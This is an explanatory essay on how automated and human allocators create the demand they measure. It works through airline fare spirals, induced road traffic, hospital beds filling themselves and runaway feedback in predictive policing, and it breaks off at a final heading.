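# Automated resource allocation that creates its own demand signals

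## How an allocator can alter the demand it measures

Organisations that allocate scarce resources, such as police patrols, warehouse stock or the top slots on a screen, usually start from records of past demand. Increasingly, they use software that repeats the allocation every day or every few seconds. The records mostly show what people used, and people can only use what was supplied. Past supply decisions therefore affect the data used to make the next ones.

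An airline that sells the same cabin at two fares, for example, must decide how many seats to hold back for people who will pay the higher one. It forecasts that demand from high-fare sales on earlier flights. Some customers would pay the high fare if they had to, but take the low one whenever it is on sale. If the airline releases a few more cheap seats, those customers switch and high-fare sales drop. The forecast of high-fare demand then drops too, so the airline holds back fewer seats on the next flight and puts more on sale at the low fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) sets out the conditions under which this happens.

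In an earlier conference paper of the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a flight with 100 seats, a high fare of 1 and a low fare of 0.7. On average, 50 customers wanted only the low fare, 50 were flexible and 50 wanted only the high fare, and they arrived in that order. The best policy holds back 95 seats for the high fare. The simulated airline began by holding back all 100, then adjusted the number after each flight based on its own high-fare sales. In ten runs of up to 2,000 flights, the number fell towards zero, the worst value. On these assumptions, expected revenue falls from about 96 a flight to about 71, even though the mix of customers stays the same.

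An *allocator* is a person, rule or AI system that repeatedly distributes a limited resource using data about demand. In the airline example, the allocator is the forecasting routine together with the booking rule. The *demand signal* is the recorded quantity that the allocator treats as demand. For the airline, this is the number of high-fare tickets sold, and in other settings it may be traffic counts, crime records, clicks or orders. *Baseline demand* is the signal the allocator would have recorded under a stated alternative allocation. *Manufactured demand* is the recorded signal minus baseline demand.

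The alternative has to be stated because there is no neutral demand figure to compare against. Kleywegt and colleagues write that, in their case, "demand" for high-fare tickets is not a well-defined quantity, because what customers buy depends on what else is on sale. An allocator can reduce demand as well as add to it. If the stated alternative is to hold back 95 seats, the airline would sell about 93 high-fare tickets. With no seats held back it sells about 4, so manufactured demand is roughly minus 89.

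Manufactured demand can be real and useful. If a bike-share operator restocks a station that used to run empty by breakfast, recorded trips go up. The extra trips, compared with leaving the station empty, are manufactured demand, but they are also real trips by people who may have wanted a bike all along. An existing wish that cost, delay or lack of exposure held back is called *latent demand*. In other cases the extra demand is wasteful, or only an artefact of recording, and the subtraction measures its size without showing its value.

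### Four routes from allocation to signal

Supplying more of something often makes it cheaper, quicker or easier to use, so people use more of it. Extra traffic on a widened road is the standard example. The added use is real, whether or not it is desirable. The airline's spiral is partly an example of this effect, since each cheap seat lets a flexible customer pay less.

An allocator can also change measured demand without changing what people want. Someone who leaves a station because it has no bikes doesn't appear in the trip data. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) flags each day on which a whole cluster of stations ran out of bikes at some moment, because that day's trip count may be too low. Since the true count is unknown, the researchers tested their method by treating the recorded trips as the truth and deleting some of them.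 *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) tries to estimate the missing riders from Citi Bike's records for Manhattan. It sets aside periods in which drop-offs far exceeded pick-ups, on the reasoning that riders there probably found a bike. Data are missing in a similar way whenever a decision determines whose results are seen. Lenders learn about repayment only from the people they lent to, and police record more of the crime in the places they patrol.

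An allocator can also alter demand through exposure. People seldom choose what they have not seen, and seeing something often enough may change what they want. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The platform displays the video prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to click on it. The click might reflect a taste the visitor already had, a new taste, or just the video's position on the page.

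Requests between machines can raise the demand signal without any matching consumer demand. To refill a reserve, for example, a shop's stock software orders more than customers bought, and the supplier's software counts the whole order as demand. Most working systems combine several of these effects, which is one reason a rising demand signal is hard to interpret.

### A loop in numbers

Suppose the demand signal would be 100 a week if the allocator supplied nothing. Each unit supplied adds *b* to the following week's signal, and the allocator always supplies exactly what the last signal showed. Then:

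next signal = 100 + *b* × last signal

The *feedback strength*, *b*, is how much the next signal changes per unit of allocation. If the signal settles at a value *s*, the next signal must also be *s*, so *s* = 100 + *b* × *s*, which gives *s* = 100/(1 − *b*).

| Feedback strength | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Settles at | Manufactured demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 187.5 | 193.8 | 200 | 100 |
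| −0.5 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 220 | 364 | 536.8 | 744.2 | never | grows without limit |

At *b* = 0.5, the remaining gap to 200 halves every week. When the allocator supplies 200, people use 200, so the forecast is exactly right even though the allocator created half the signal. At *b* = −0.5, the signal swings above and below 67 before settling near it. At *b* = 1.2, each unit supplied creates demand for more than one further unit, and growth stops only when the money or the stock runs out.

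These figures assume that the alternative was to supply nothing. If the alternative had been a fixed supply of 100 units a week, the signal at *b* = 0.5 would have been 150, and only 50 of the 200 would count as manufactured. The relevant comparison depends on what the organisation could realistically have done instead.

A loop with positive *b* is self-reinforcing, and a loop with negative *b* is self-correcting. Neither label implies that the loop is good or bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts that a patient will probably die, so staff withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The other predicts that a discharged patient will soon return to hospital, so staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. This self-correcting loop is the purpose of the second model, even though it makes the prediction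 look wrong.

The sign of *b* does not settle whether a loop is stable either. At *b* = −1.2, with demand unable to fall below zero, the signal flips between 100 and 0 forever. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, recommend asking whether a system converges, and to what, before asking whether its feedback is positive or negative. That seems right. (They also write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, which is too strong: the loop with *b* = 0.5 is linear and reinforcing, and it settles.)

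### Goodhart's law, forecast error and outside change

Goodhart's law is the idea most easily confused with this one. In its popular wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Charles Goodhart's 1975 version, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, concerned statistical regularities that collapse once somebody uses them for control. The two ideas overlap when people inflate a demand signal because it governs what they get. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) describes planners who hand out scarce supplies according to self-reported need, which gives recipients a reason to overstate it. The US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states may have done so.

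Manufactured demand doesn't require anyone to manipulate the measure. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), drivers leaving a concert all take the route their navigation system predicts to be fastest, and so jam it. Goodhart's law, by contrast, can hold without feedback. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a coach who picks basketball players on height alone will be disappointed because height is only part of ability, even though the selection doesn't change anyone's height. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the law through the discrepancy between a proxy and the goal it stands for, whereas manufactured demand is the difference between the values of a single measure under two allocations.

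Ordinary forecast error is a separate problem, as the airline example shows. A manager who wrongly assumes that no customer is flexible, and who never revises the forecast, holds back 70 seats instead of 95. On the simulation's assumptions, that mistake costs about 5 per flight, and the loss doesn't grow. The collapse to 71 comes only when the manager keeps refining the wrong model with sales figures that the model's own decisions produced. More data normally reduces forecast error, but here it made the decisions worse. In the numerical loop at *b* = 0.5, manufactured demand is at its largest even though no forecast error remains.

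Demand also changes for reasons unrelated to the allocator. Machine-learning researchers call any change over time in the process that generates a model's data *concept drift*. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) divides it into performative drift, which the model causes, and intrinsic drift, which comes from elsewhere. At a hospital, an ageing population causes intrinsic drift by changing who arrives, while a new triage system may cause performative drift as patients respond to it. Both can happen at once, and the loop then amplifies or dampens the outside change. If the 100 in the numerical example rises to 120 for an external reason, the signal at *b* = 0.5 eventually rises from 200 to 240. An analyst who took the records at face value would see an increase of 40, though only 20 came from outside.

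### Early history and the modern classification

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that altered the outcome, so statistics and economic theory alone could not produce accurate forecasts. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is failing, and mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Merton's main subject was racial discrimination, and one of his examples is effectively an allocation loop: white officials who thought Black pupils inferior withheld money from their schools, then cited the small number of Black graduates as proof. In 1954 Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered Morgenstern.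 Suppose that publishing a forecast of 60% for a candidate would produce a vote of 55%, and publishing 40% would produce 45%. If the vote changes with the forecast without jumps, some forecast in between must exactly match the vote it produces.

The 1954 result shows only that such a forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find it, forecasters would need to know the whole response, including how far people will believe them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always find well-calibrated predictions, even if the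 response has jumps, but that these predictions can be nearly useless. The 200 in the numerical loop is a forecast of the 1954 kind, and the fact that it comes true is not evidence that 200 units were worth supplying.

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and classified feedback loops in machine-learning systems by the part of the decision process that the decision changes. A *sampling* loop changes who takes part. For example, people whose accents a voice assistant mishears stop using it, so later training data come from everybody else. An *individual* loop changes the people themselves, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions, while a *feature* loop changes only the recorded facts about them. An *outcome* loop changes the result that the model predicts, as when a lender who fears default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. An *ML model* loop changes which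 cases enter the training data. The individual and feature loops also have adversarial versions, in which people react strategically. For example, applicants who know a college's admission rule may become better students, or may just drill for the test.

The four routes only partly match the five loops in this scheme. Selective recording is mostly an ML model loop, but it also includes some feature loops. Viewing time, for example, depends on what a platform showed, even if nobody's interests changed. Exposure produces an individual loop when it changes tastes. Cheaper use can bring in new people, which is a sampling loop, or lead existing users to do more, which is closer to an outcome loop. Requests between machines don't clearly fit any of the loops, because all five run inside a single decision process, whereas a shop's order leaves one process and enters another as data. To the supplier's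 analysts, that order looks just like an outside change in demand.

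## Induced demand in roads and hospitals

Road builders saw demand follow supply long before anyone automated a forecast. In 1925 Britain opened the Great West Road to relieve an older route out of London. A 1938 government survey reported that the new road immediately carried four and a half times the old route's traffic, that traffic on the old route did not fall, and that traffic on both had grown steadily since. Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, calls this the earliest official example he knows of.

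*Induced traffic* is the extra vehicle traffic that results from a road improvement. *Induced demand* is the wider term for extra use that appears because added capacity made use cheaper or quicker, whether the users are drivers, rail passengers or hospital patients.

### From a wider road to a higher traffic count

If a city adds a lane to a congested motorway, the same cars spread over more lanes on the first morning, so each trip takes less time. Handy and Volker (2025) point out in *Induced Travel Primer*, a Californian policy brief, that the trip may also become more predictable and feel less stressful. Drivers on parallel streets then switch to the motorway. People who used to leave at six to beat the traffic go back to leaving at half past seven, and some train passengers drive instead.

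Later, people start making trips they used to skip, or drive to a better shop farther away. Over the years, some take jobs or houses that were too far away at the old journey times, haulage firms move their depots, and developers build near the junctions. Each change puts more vehicles on the road and slows it down again. Growth stops once the delay is long enough to put off the next driver, which can take years. SACTRA, the committee that advised the British government on trunk roads, concluded in 1994 that induced traffic may double between the first and fifth years after a road opens.

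Counters beside the motorway record all of these vehicles. Planners use the counts to forecast traffic, conclude that the road will soon be full, and propose another lane. British road policy worked roughly this way for decades, an approach nicknamed "predict and provide".

The counters do not record where the vehicles came from. Some trips are diverted from another route, hour or mode of transport. A driver who only changes route adds little to traffic across the city, while someone who gives up the train adds a car. Handy and Volker therefore define induced travel as the net increase in vehicle miles over the whole network. Other trips are latent demand released by the faster road, such as a visit to a relative that somebody wanted to make but skipped because it took two hours. Still others are new, such as the commute from a housing estate that would not exist without the road. The last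 two kinds are hard to separate, since the commuter may already have wanted a bigger house.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Goodwin describes how British appraisals treat a road that "unlocks" a housing development. If the local plan already called for the houses, appraisers attribute the residents' traffic to the plan rather than to the road. Yet they sometimes credit the road with the economic benefits of the same kind of development. Goodwin thinks this inconsistency can bias the result, and that seems right.

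### How much traffic new lanes bring

Researchers usually express the effect as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in use for a 1% change in capacity or cost. Cities with more road have more traffic, but that comparison alone doesn't give the elasticity, because governments don't place roads at random. Suppose planners widen a town's road because a large factory is about to open. Traffic grows by 25%, but it would have grown by 20% without the widening. Attributing the full 25% to the road overstates its effect fivefold. If governments instead build roads to help declining towns, the comparison understates the effect, because traffic there would otherwise have fallen.

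Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied this problem for US interstate highways. They used official figures for lane-kilometres and traffic in 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. The federal government uses the same figures to plan and to share out highway money, so they are a demand signal. To separate the effect of roads from the reasons for building them, Duranton and Turner looked for *instruments*, which are facts that influenced how many lanes an area got but had no other connection to how much people there drive today.

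Duranton and Turner used three networks from old maps to predict today's road supply. The first was a 1947 plan for the interstate network, which officials drew up to link the population centres of the time and to serve national defence. The second was the railway network of 1898, since builders later turned many abandoned lines into roads. The third was the routes that explorers took between 1835 and 1850, when they were looking for easy ways across the country. None of these people could have anticipated commuter traffic in 1983. Duranton and Turner then estimated how traffic varied with the part of today's road supply that the old maps predict. They had to control for population, because the 1947 plan gave bigger cities more road and bigger cities have more traffic for other reasons.

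Their preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.03, which means that 10% more interstate brings about 10% more driving on it. The standard error is 0.11, so anything from about 0.8 to 1.25 is compatible with the data. The three instruments give somewhat different estimates when used one at a time (1.10 for the highway plan, 1.03 for the railways and 0.75 for the explorers). But comparing each area with itself over time also gives about 1. That method has quite different weaknesses, so it would be surprising if the errors all happened to produce the same answer. For other major urban roads, the old maps were poor predictors, so the evidence comes from ordinary regressions, which mostly give somewhat lower figures.

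The corrected estimate was slightly higher than the uncorrected one, which was 0.86. Duranton and Turner take this as a hint that governments had put interstates in areas where demand for travel was relatively low. The study therefore provides strong evidence that lanes bring traffic, but no support for the other half of the loop, in which high traffic brought those areas more lanes.

New lanes also did not cause most of the growth in American traffic. Between 1983 and 2003, the average area's interstate lane-kilometres grew by 12%, while traffic on them more than doubled. If the elasticity is 1 and the stated alternative is "no new lanes after 1983", manufactured demand was about 11% of traffic in 2003.

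Duranton and Turner attribute 19–29% of the extra traffic to trucks, 5–21% to people moving into the area, and 0–10% to diversion from other roads. Existing households account for at least 9%, or about four times that if all their extra driving was on interstates. The low ends of these ranges add up to about a third of the increase and the high ends to nearly all of it, so the breakdown is much less certain than the total. Buses made no clear difference to traffic, which fits with induced demand, because when a driver switches to the bus, the space left on the road attracts another driver.

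### Other estimates and a worked example

Earlier studies of American states and counties, which Duranton and Turner review, generally found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Caltrans, California's transport department, now officially relies on a calculator that uses higher values, 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. In an example from UCLA ITS, a transport research institute, the calculator estimates that 20 new lane-miles in the Riverside–San Bernardino area would add 100.9 million vehicle miles a year. Using an elasticity of 1 amounts to assuming that each new lane will carry as much traffic as the region's average existing lane. That is reasonable for a typical project but could be badly wrong for a particular one. Caltrans accepts that the effect will vary by region and wants more research on real locations.

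European figures are harder to put on the same scale. Goodwin cites a 1968 British Ministry of Transport finding that large schemes often carried 5–25% more traffic than the normal forecast, but that is a share of traffic on a scheme, not an elasticity. A 2018 review for the Department for Transport confirmed that induced traffic exists and may be significant, but found the estimates too varied to give a single figure for its size. The effect also works in reverse. Goodwin and colleagues collected about 100 cases, mainly of authorities taking road space away from general traffic, and found that some traffic disappeared and the disruption was often less than feared.

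The difference between an elasticity of 0.5 and one of 1 is larger than it may sound. Imagine a city with 1,000 lane-kilometres of motorway carrying 10 million vehicle-kilometres a day, which then builds 10% more:

| Elasticity | Lane-kilometres | Daily vehicle-kilometres | Traffic per lane-kilometre | Change in crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no induced traffic) | 1,100 | 10.0 million | 9,091 | −9.1% |
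| 0.5 | 1,100 | 10.5 million | 9,545 | −4.5% |
| 1 | 1,100 | 11.0 million | 10,000 | none |

At 0.5, the city gets about half the relief it would get if nobody changed their behaviour, and at 1 it gets more travel and no relief.

Suppose outside growth pushes traffic per lane 10% above the planners' target, and they keep building until it comes back down. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first 10% of new road brings 5% more traffic, the next 5% brings 2.5%, and so on. The planners can stop after adding about 21% more road, roughly double their original estimate. At an elasticity of 1, every new lane fills to the same level as the old ones, so traffic per lane stays 10% over the target however much they build. Elasticity plays the same role here as feedback strength in the earlier numerical loop, with 1 as the point beyond which the loop can't settle.

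### How British appraisals missed induced traffic

To decide whether a road is worth building, an appraiser forecasts conditions with and without it, and values the difference. Goodwin's report explains why leaving out induced traffic distorts both forecasts. A fixed traffic forecast overstates how bad conditions would get without the road, because worsening congestion would put some people off driving, and how good they would get with it, because the road would attract extra drivers.

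Suppose an appraiser forecasts that a journey will take 40 minutes without the scheme and 25 with it, a saving of 15 minutes. If congestion would have limited traffic enough to keep the journey to 36 minutes without the scheme, and induced traffic raises the time with it to 29, the saving is only 7 minutes. The two four-minute errors together more than double the apparent benefit.

British officials knew about induced traffic by the 1930s and taught their road planners to allow for it in the early 1970s. Then, in the late 1970s, the ministry decided that new capacity made no material difference to traffic except in a few special cases, such as new estuary crossings. Goodwin has found no published evidence that justified the change. SACTRA's 1994 report largely reversed it. (Goodwin helped write that report, so he is not a neutral party, though he now says that part of its theoretical framework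 was wrong and apologises for it.)

A separate problem was making the forecasts worse. From 1989 onwards, every official forecast overestimated national traffic growth:

| Forecast made in | Period | Central forecast of growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1982–1995 | 29% | 51% |
| 1989 | 1988–2025 | 112% | 44% |
| 1997 | 1996–2025 | 52% | 22% |
| 2008 | 2003–2025 | 32% | 11% |
| 2015 | 2015–2025 | 23% | 9% |

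The forecasts from 2008 on are for England only, and the figures for actual growth to 2025 are provisional. Even the lowest scenarios were usually too high, although the one from 2015 (10%) came close. Goodwin attributes the errors mainly to overoptimistic assumptions about income and population, and to a lasting fall in driving among younger generations. The forecasts were already too high before the pandemic, so it doesn't explain the errors.

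These two mistakes hid each other. National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major trunk roads, has evaluated every major scheme opened since 2002. Until 2024 its evaluators looked for induced traffic by comparing traffic on the finished road with the original forecast, and they reported no sign of it in a large and growing majority of schemes.

In a hypothetical example of this mistake, a road carries 100 units of traffic before it is widened. The forecast, which assumes strong national growth and no induced traffic, is 130. National growth turns out to be weak, and traffic on similar roads that were not widened rises to just 110. The widened road carries 122. The evaluators see no induced traffic because this is 8 units below the forecast. But it is 12 units above the traffic on the similar roads, an increase the evaluators miss because the forecast overestimated background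 traffic by 20 units.

Analysts working for the countryside charity CPRE made this criticism in 2006 and again in 2017. When they used comparable roads as the baseline, they found induced traffic at about the levels SACTRA had reported, or higher. National Highways adopted a similar method in 2024, though choosing the comparison roads raises its own difficulties. It still used the old method in nearly all the reports it released in February 2026, but in at least one, on two stretches of the M1, it attributed growth above the national and regional trends to the project. That evaluation covers the period to 2022, so the pandemic affects its results, and Goodwin treats it only as a demonstration of the method. He recommends recalculating induced traffic for all of the roughly 100 schemes. Until someone does, researchers can learn little about induced traffic from one of the world's largest collections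 of before-and-after road data.

Another gap concerns freight, because official British guidance generally assumes that a new road changes the routes of lorries and vans but not the total amount they drive. Goodwin calls that assumption "simply wrong", citing many studies in which freight traffic responds to fuel prices. Duranton and Turner's American estimates support him, with truck traffic responding to new interstates at least as strongly as other traffic.

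Similar problems occur in California, where the law requires highway reviews to assess induced driving. Streetsblog SF's *Freeway Expansion = Additional Driving* (2021) reports on a UC Davis study of five highway expansions, which found that all five environmental reviews underestimated induced driving and two did not estimate it at all. Volker and Handy, in *Review of LA Metro's Proposed Induced VMT Estimation Methods*, write that effectively no travel demand model now used in California can pass the state's checklist for estimating induced driving.

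### Whether induced travel is a benefit

People presumably make extra trips because the trips are worth something to them. A road that fills with new traffic is serving more people, and it would be odd to count all of that traffic as failure. Goodwin agrees that induced travellers benefit. Their gain should be compared with the delay and pollution they impose on everyone else.

Economists estimate how much new drivers gain from a road improvement with the "rule of a half". Suppose the improvement cuts a trip from 30 minutes to 24. Existing drivers save 6 minutes each. Some new drivers would have come for a saving of 1 minute, so they gain about 5. Others needed almost the full 6 and gain almost nothing. On average, new drivers gain about half as much as existing drivers, or 3 minutes.

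Suppose there are 1,000 existing drivers, and the improvement would cut their trip to 20 minutes if no new traffic appeared, saving them 10,000 minutes in total. Instead, 200 new drivers arrive and the trip takes 24 minutes. The newcomers gain 600 minutes, but their arrival reduces the existing drivers' savings by 4,000 minutes, to 6,000. The total benefit is 6,600 minutes, about a third less than promised. Whether that justifies the building cost is a separate calculation.

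The balance depends almost entirely on congestion. In this example, if the newcomers slowed each trip by less than about 55 seconds, they would gain more than others lost. A fairly empty rural road might meet that condition if it and the roads around it stay uncongested for the life of the scheme, which Goodwin says is rare. Pollution and noise also count against the extra traffic. Wider economic gains, such as firms reaching new markets, could still make it worthwhile, but they are harder to measure than delay. Road pricing would also change the balance by making drivers take account of the delay they cause.

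An elasticity of exactly 1 undermines the claim that everyone on the road gains. If crowding returns to its old level, so do journey times, and the rule of a half then gives newcomers no benefit. The economist John Dodgson told SACTRA that a road that filled up instantly and completely would bring no benefit, but that any delay in filling up would give drivers some gain in the meantime. Goodwin considers the instant case unrealistic because it requires many potential drivers with exactly the same threshold for travelling. The American estimate can't settle whether drivers gain, since its margin of error includes 0.8, at which 10% more road would still reduce crowding by about 2%.

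Extra use can also make a service better. Goodwin notes that bus and rail planners mostly welcome induced passengers, except when they cause crowding at busy times. But if a new road draws passengers away from buses, the operator may cut services or raise fares, which pushes more people into cars. In the worst case, known as the Downs–Thomson paradox, a bigger road leaves both drivers and bus passengers worse off.

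### Hospital beds

In 1961 Milton Roemer argued that hospital capacity generates its own demand, an idea now known as *Roemer's law*. The mechanism differs from the one on roads because drivers decide for themselves whether a trip is worth the time, while patients usually rely on a doctor to tell them whether they need to be in hospital. If a bed is free and the hospital earns money by filling it, a doctor may admit a borderline patient they would have treated as an outpatient had the hospital been full.

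The early evidence was a correlation between the number of hospital beds in a place and the number of hospital patients. This could mean that having more beds leads to more admissions, that sicker places build more beds, or that doctors who favour intensive treatment tend to work where beds are plentiful. A later American study found the same pattern after adjusting for differences in population health, but unmeasured differences could still explain it. Using the number of empty beds instead creates another problem. Every admission fills a bed, so hospitals that admit freely will have few empty ones, which will make it look as if spare capacity reduces admissions.

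Tang and Noguchi's working paper *Do Hospital Beds Fill Themselves?* (2025, revised January 2026) used Japan's response to COVID-19 to get around this. Japan fixes the number of hospital beds in each local medical area under a six-year plan. During the pandemic, prefectures ordered hospitals to reserve some of those beds for COVID patients, in numbers that depended on local infections. This left fewer beds for other patients, for reasons unrelated to how doctors treated other illnesses.

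The researchers tracked insurance claims from people aged 75 and over in 324 areas from December 2021 to November 2022, excluding anyone who had caught COVID or had a respiratory disease. On average, 26% of beds were empty. For each extra percentage point of beds reserved for COVID, the share of empty beds fell by about 0.6 points.

When the share of empty beds rose by one percentage point, a patient's chance of being in hospital in a given month rose by 0.041 percentage points, from a base of about 4%. Doctor visits fell slightly and inpatient costs rose by 1.4%. So doctors were moving some patients from outpatient care into hospital, adding roughly one admission for every hundred. The effect was concentrated in areas with many doctors and many beds. Elsewhere, the effect on admissions was close to zero. That makes sense if filling a spare bed also requires an available doctor. The number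 of nurses per bed made little difference.

COVID waves may also have changed hospital care in other ways, such as by pulling doctors onto COVID wards or keeping nervous patients at home. Tang and Noguchi adjusted for local case numbers and found that the share of patients seeking care stayed steady through the waves, but they couldn't observe where individual doctors were working. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the main admissions estimate is 0.022 in an appendix, about half the figure in the body of the paper.

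It is much less clear whether the extra admissions did any good. Fewer admissions when beds are scarce could mean that doctors stopped admitting people who didn't need hospital care, or that people who did need it went without. Tang and Noguchi favour the first reading because they found no detectable effect on deaths, but their estimate is too imprecise to support it. Against an average of 1.2 deaths per 1,000 people a month, the confidence interval for a one-point rise in empty beds runs from about 1 fewer death to 1.1 more, which is consistent with anything from a fall of four-fifths in the death rate to a near doubling. Deaths also don't measure a patient's comfort or recovery, or the relief for a family that can no longer cope at home.

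The number of empty beds supports their reading better, because it suggests that few areas were short of space. So does evidence from newborn care in the United States. Tang and Noguchi cite a 2016 study which found that spare beds in neonatal intensive care hardly affected the treatment of the sickest babies but increased admissions among babies whose need was a matter of judgement. A 2024 study in Texas found more use of intensive care among babies born at or near full term, with no detectable reduction in adverse events.

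Japan's official formula for the number of hospital beds in an area multiplies the population in each age group by a discharge rate and an average length of stay, adjusts for patients who cross area boundaries, and divides by a target occupancy rate. When doctors admit extra patients because beds are free, the discharge rate rises, which can raise the number of beds the formula gives six years later. Tang and Noguchi didn't test whether this happens, and the government has been trying to reduce the country's total number of beds.

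## Police patrols and the crime they record

Police records can show more crime in a place even when no more crime has happened there, whereas a hospital that fills its spare beds does treat more patients. Most police records begin when a member of the public reports something, such as a missing car, or when an officer on patrol sees something, such as a drug deal. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind *reported incidents* and the second *discovered incidents*.

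The owner of a stolen car will probably call the police no matter where officers are patrolling, but nobody records a drug deal unless an officer sees it. If a department patrols most where it has the most records, it will discover more incidents there. Next month's records will then seem to justify the patrols, even if people deal drugs just as often in other parts of the city.

### How PredPol scores a map square

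PredPol is the best-known program that turns crime records into patrol locations. According to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the think tank R Street, it grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, and became the most widely used software of its kind in the United States. PredPol divides a city into squares 500 feet on each side and scores every square before each shift. Officers receive a map of the squares with the highest scores. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) describes a large US jurisdiction where the map showed 24 squares per district and the department told officers to visit them between calls.

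The scoring formula comes from earthquake research. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, and crimes cluster in a similar way, since burglars return to streets they know and gangs retaliate. For each square:

score = *μ* + the sum, over past incidents in the square, of *θω* × e^(−*ω* × days since the incident)

Here *μ* is the square's background rate, the expected number of incidents per day when there have been no recent incidents there. Each incident leads to *θ* further incidents on average, and *ω* sets how fast that extra risk fades.

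Suppose *θ* is 0.3 and *ω* is 0.1. A burglary adds 0.03 to its square's score, and this addition halves about every seven days. Square A has a background rate of 0.02 and no recent incidents. Square B has a background rate of 0.01 but had a burglary yesterday, so its score is about 0.037. B ranks above A until 11 days after the burglary. If an officer who visits B during that time logs another offence, B gains another 0.03 and stays on the map longer.

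PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past incidents. Its founders have presented this as a protection against profiling, because the program holds no personal information. It also has no data on where officers were, so there is no way to tell from its data whether a square with no recorded incidents was safe or unwatched.

### The urn model

To study the loop on its own, Ensign and colleagues modelled a city with one officer and two areas, A and B. In their model, an urn contains one red ball for each recorded incident in A and one black ball for each in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area that matches its colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime that day, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. Each area's chance of a patrol therefore equals its share of the records.

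If crime is equally common in A and B, each should get half the patrols. But in the urn model, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting records. (A's long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls.) Starting from 6 records in A and 4 in B, A ends up with 60% of patrols on average, but 95% of runs finish between about 30% and 86%. Starting from 600 and 400, nearly all runs finish between 57% and 63%. A department with a long history is therefore no better off, because the extra records make the old imbalance more likely to persist. An area that gets 60% of the patrols produces 60% of the discoveries, so nothing in the data contradicts the split.

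Now suppose that an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols should be proportional to crime, A should get 10/21 of them, or about 48%. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn ends up sending every patrol to B. Similarly, if one savings account earns 10% interest and another earns 11%, the second eventually holds nearly all the money.

The proof doesn't establish how fast the drift is, and for areas this similar it would be extremely slow. Ignoring chance, if both areas start with 100 records, B needs about 200,000 records before it gets two-thirds of the patrols, so no department will ever see that happen. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with figures for two areas of Oakland, California, where they estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day. They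 gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The busier area should have received 57% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days, the runs converged on sending every patrol there.

### Adding reports from the public

The public reports most burglaries and car thefts, so a realistic model needs reported incidents too. Ensign and colleagues extended the urn so that residents of both areas report crimes every day, wherever the officer is. Let *w* be the weight of reports in the record and 1 − *w* the weight of discoveries. The split settles when A's share of the new records equals its share of the patrols, *x*. With rates of 10% and 11%:

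A's new records = 0.10 × (1 − *w*) × *x* + 0.10 × *w*

B's new records = 0.11 × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *x*) + 0.11 × *w*

Setting *x* equal to A's records divided by the total gives the quadratic equation in the paper. Its solutions are:

| Weight of reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (its true share of crime) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Even a few reports stop the runaway, because they keep arriving from A however rarely the officer goes there. The loop still exaggerates how far A's share falls below an even split. The true gap is 2.4 points, but it grows to 3.6 points when both kinds of record have equal weight, and to 12.4 points when reports have a tenth of the weight.

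The feedback strength, *b*, explains the difference. Moving one percentage point of patrols from A to B shifts about a third of a point of the next records when the weights are equal, and about 0.8 of a point when reports have a tenth of the weight. The multiplier from the earlier numerical loop, 1/(1 − *b*), is then 1.5 in the first case and roughly 5.5 in the second, close to the stretching in the table.

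Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot eliminate the loop, and they propose a correction that discards some discovered incidents. They are right in principle, but at equal weights the error here is only about one percentage point, which would hardly matter. A department that wants to know its risk should first find out how much of its data comes from its own patrols.

PredPol did worse than the urn model in tests. In 300 one-year simulations on the Oakland data, its patrol split fluctuated wildly from run to run. The algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents.

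### Where the assumptions fail

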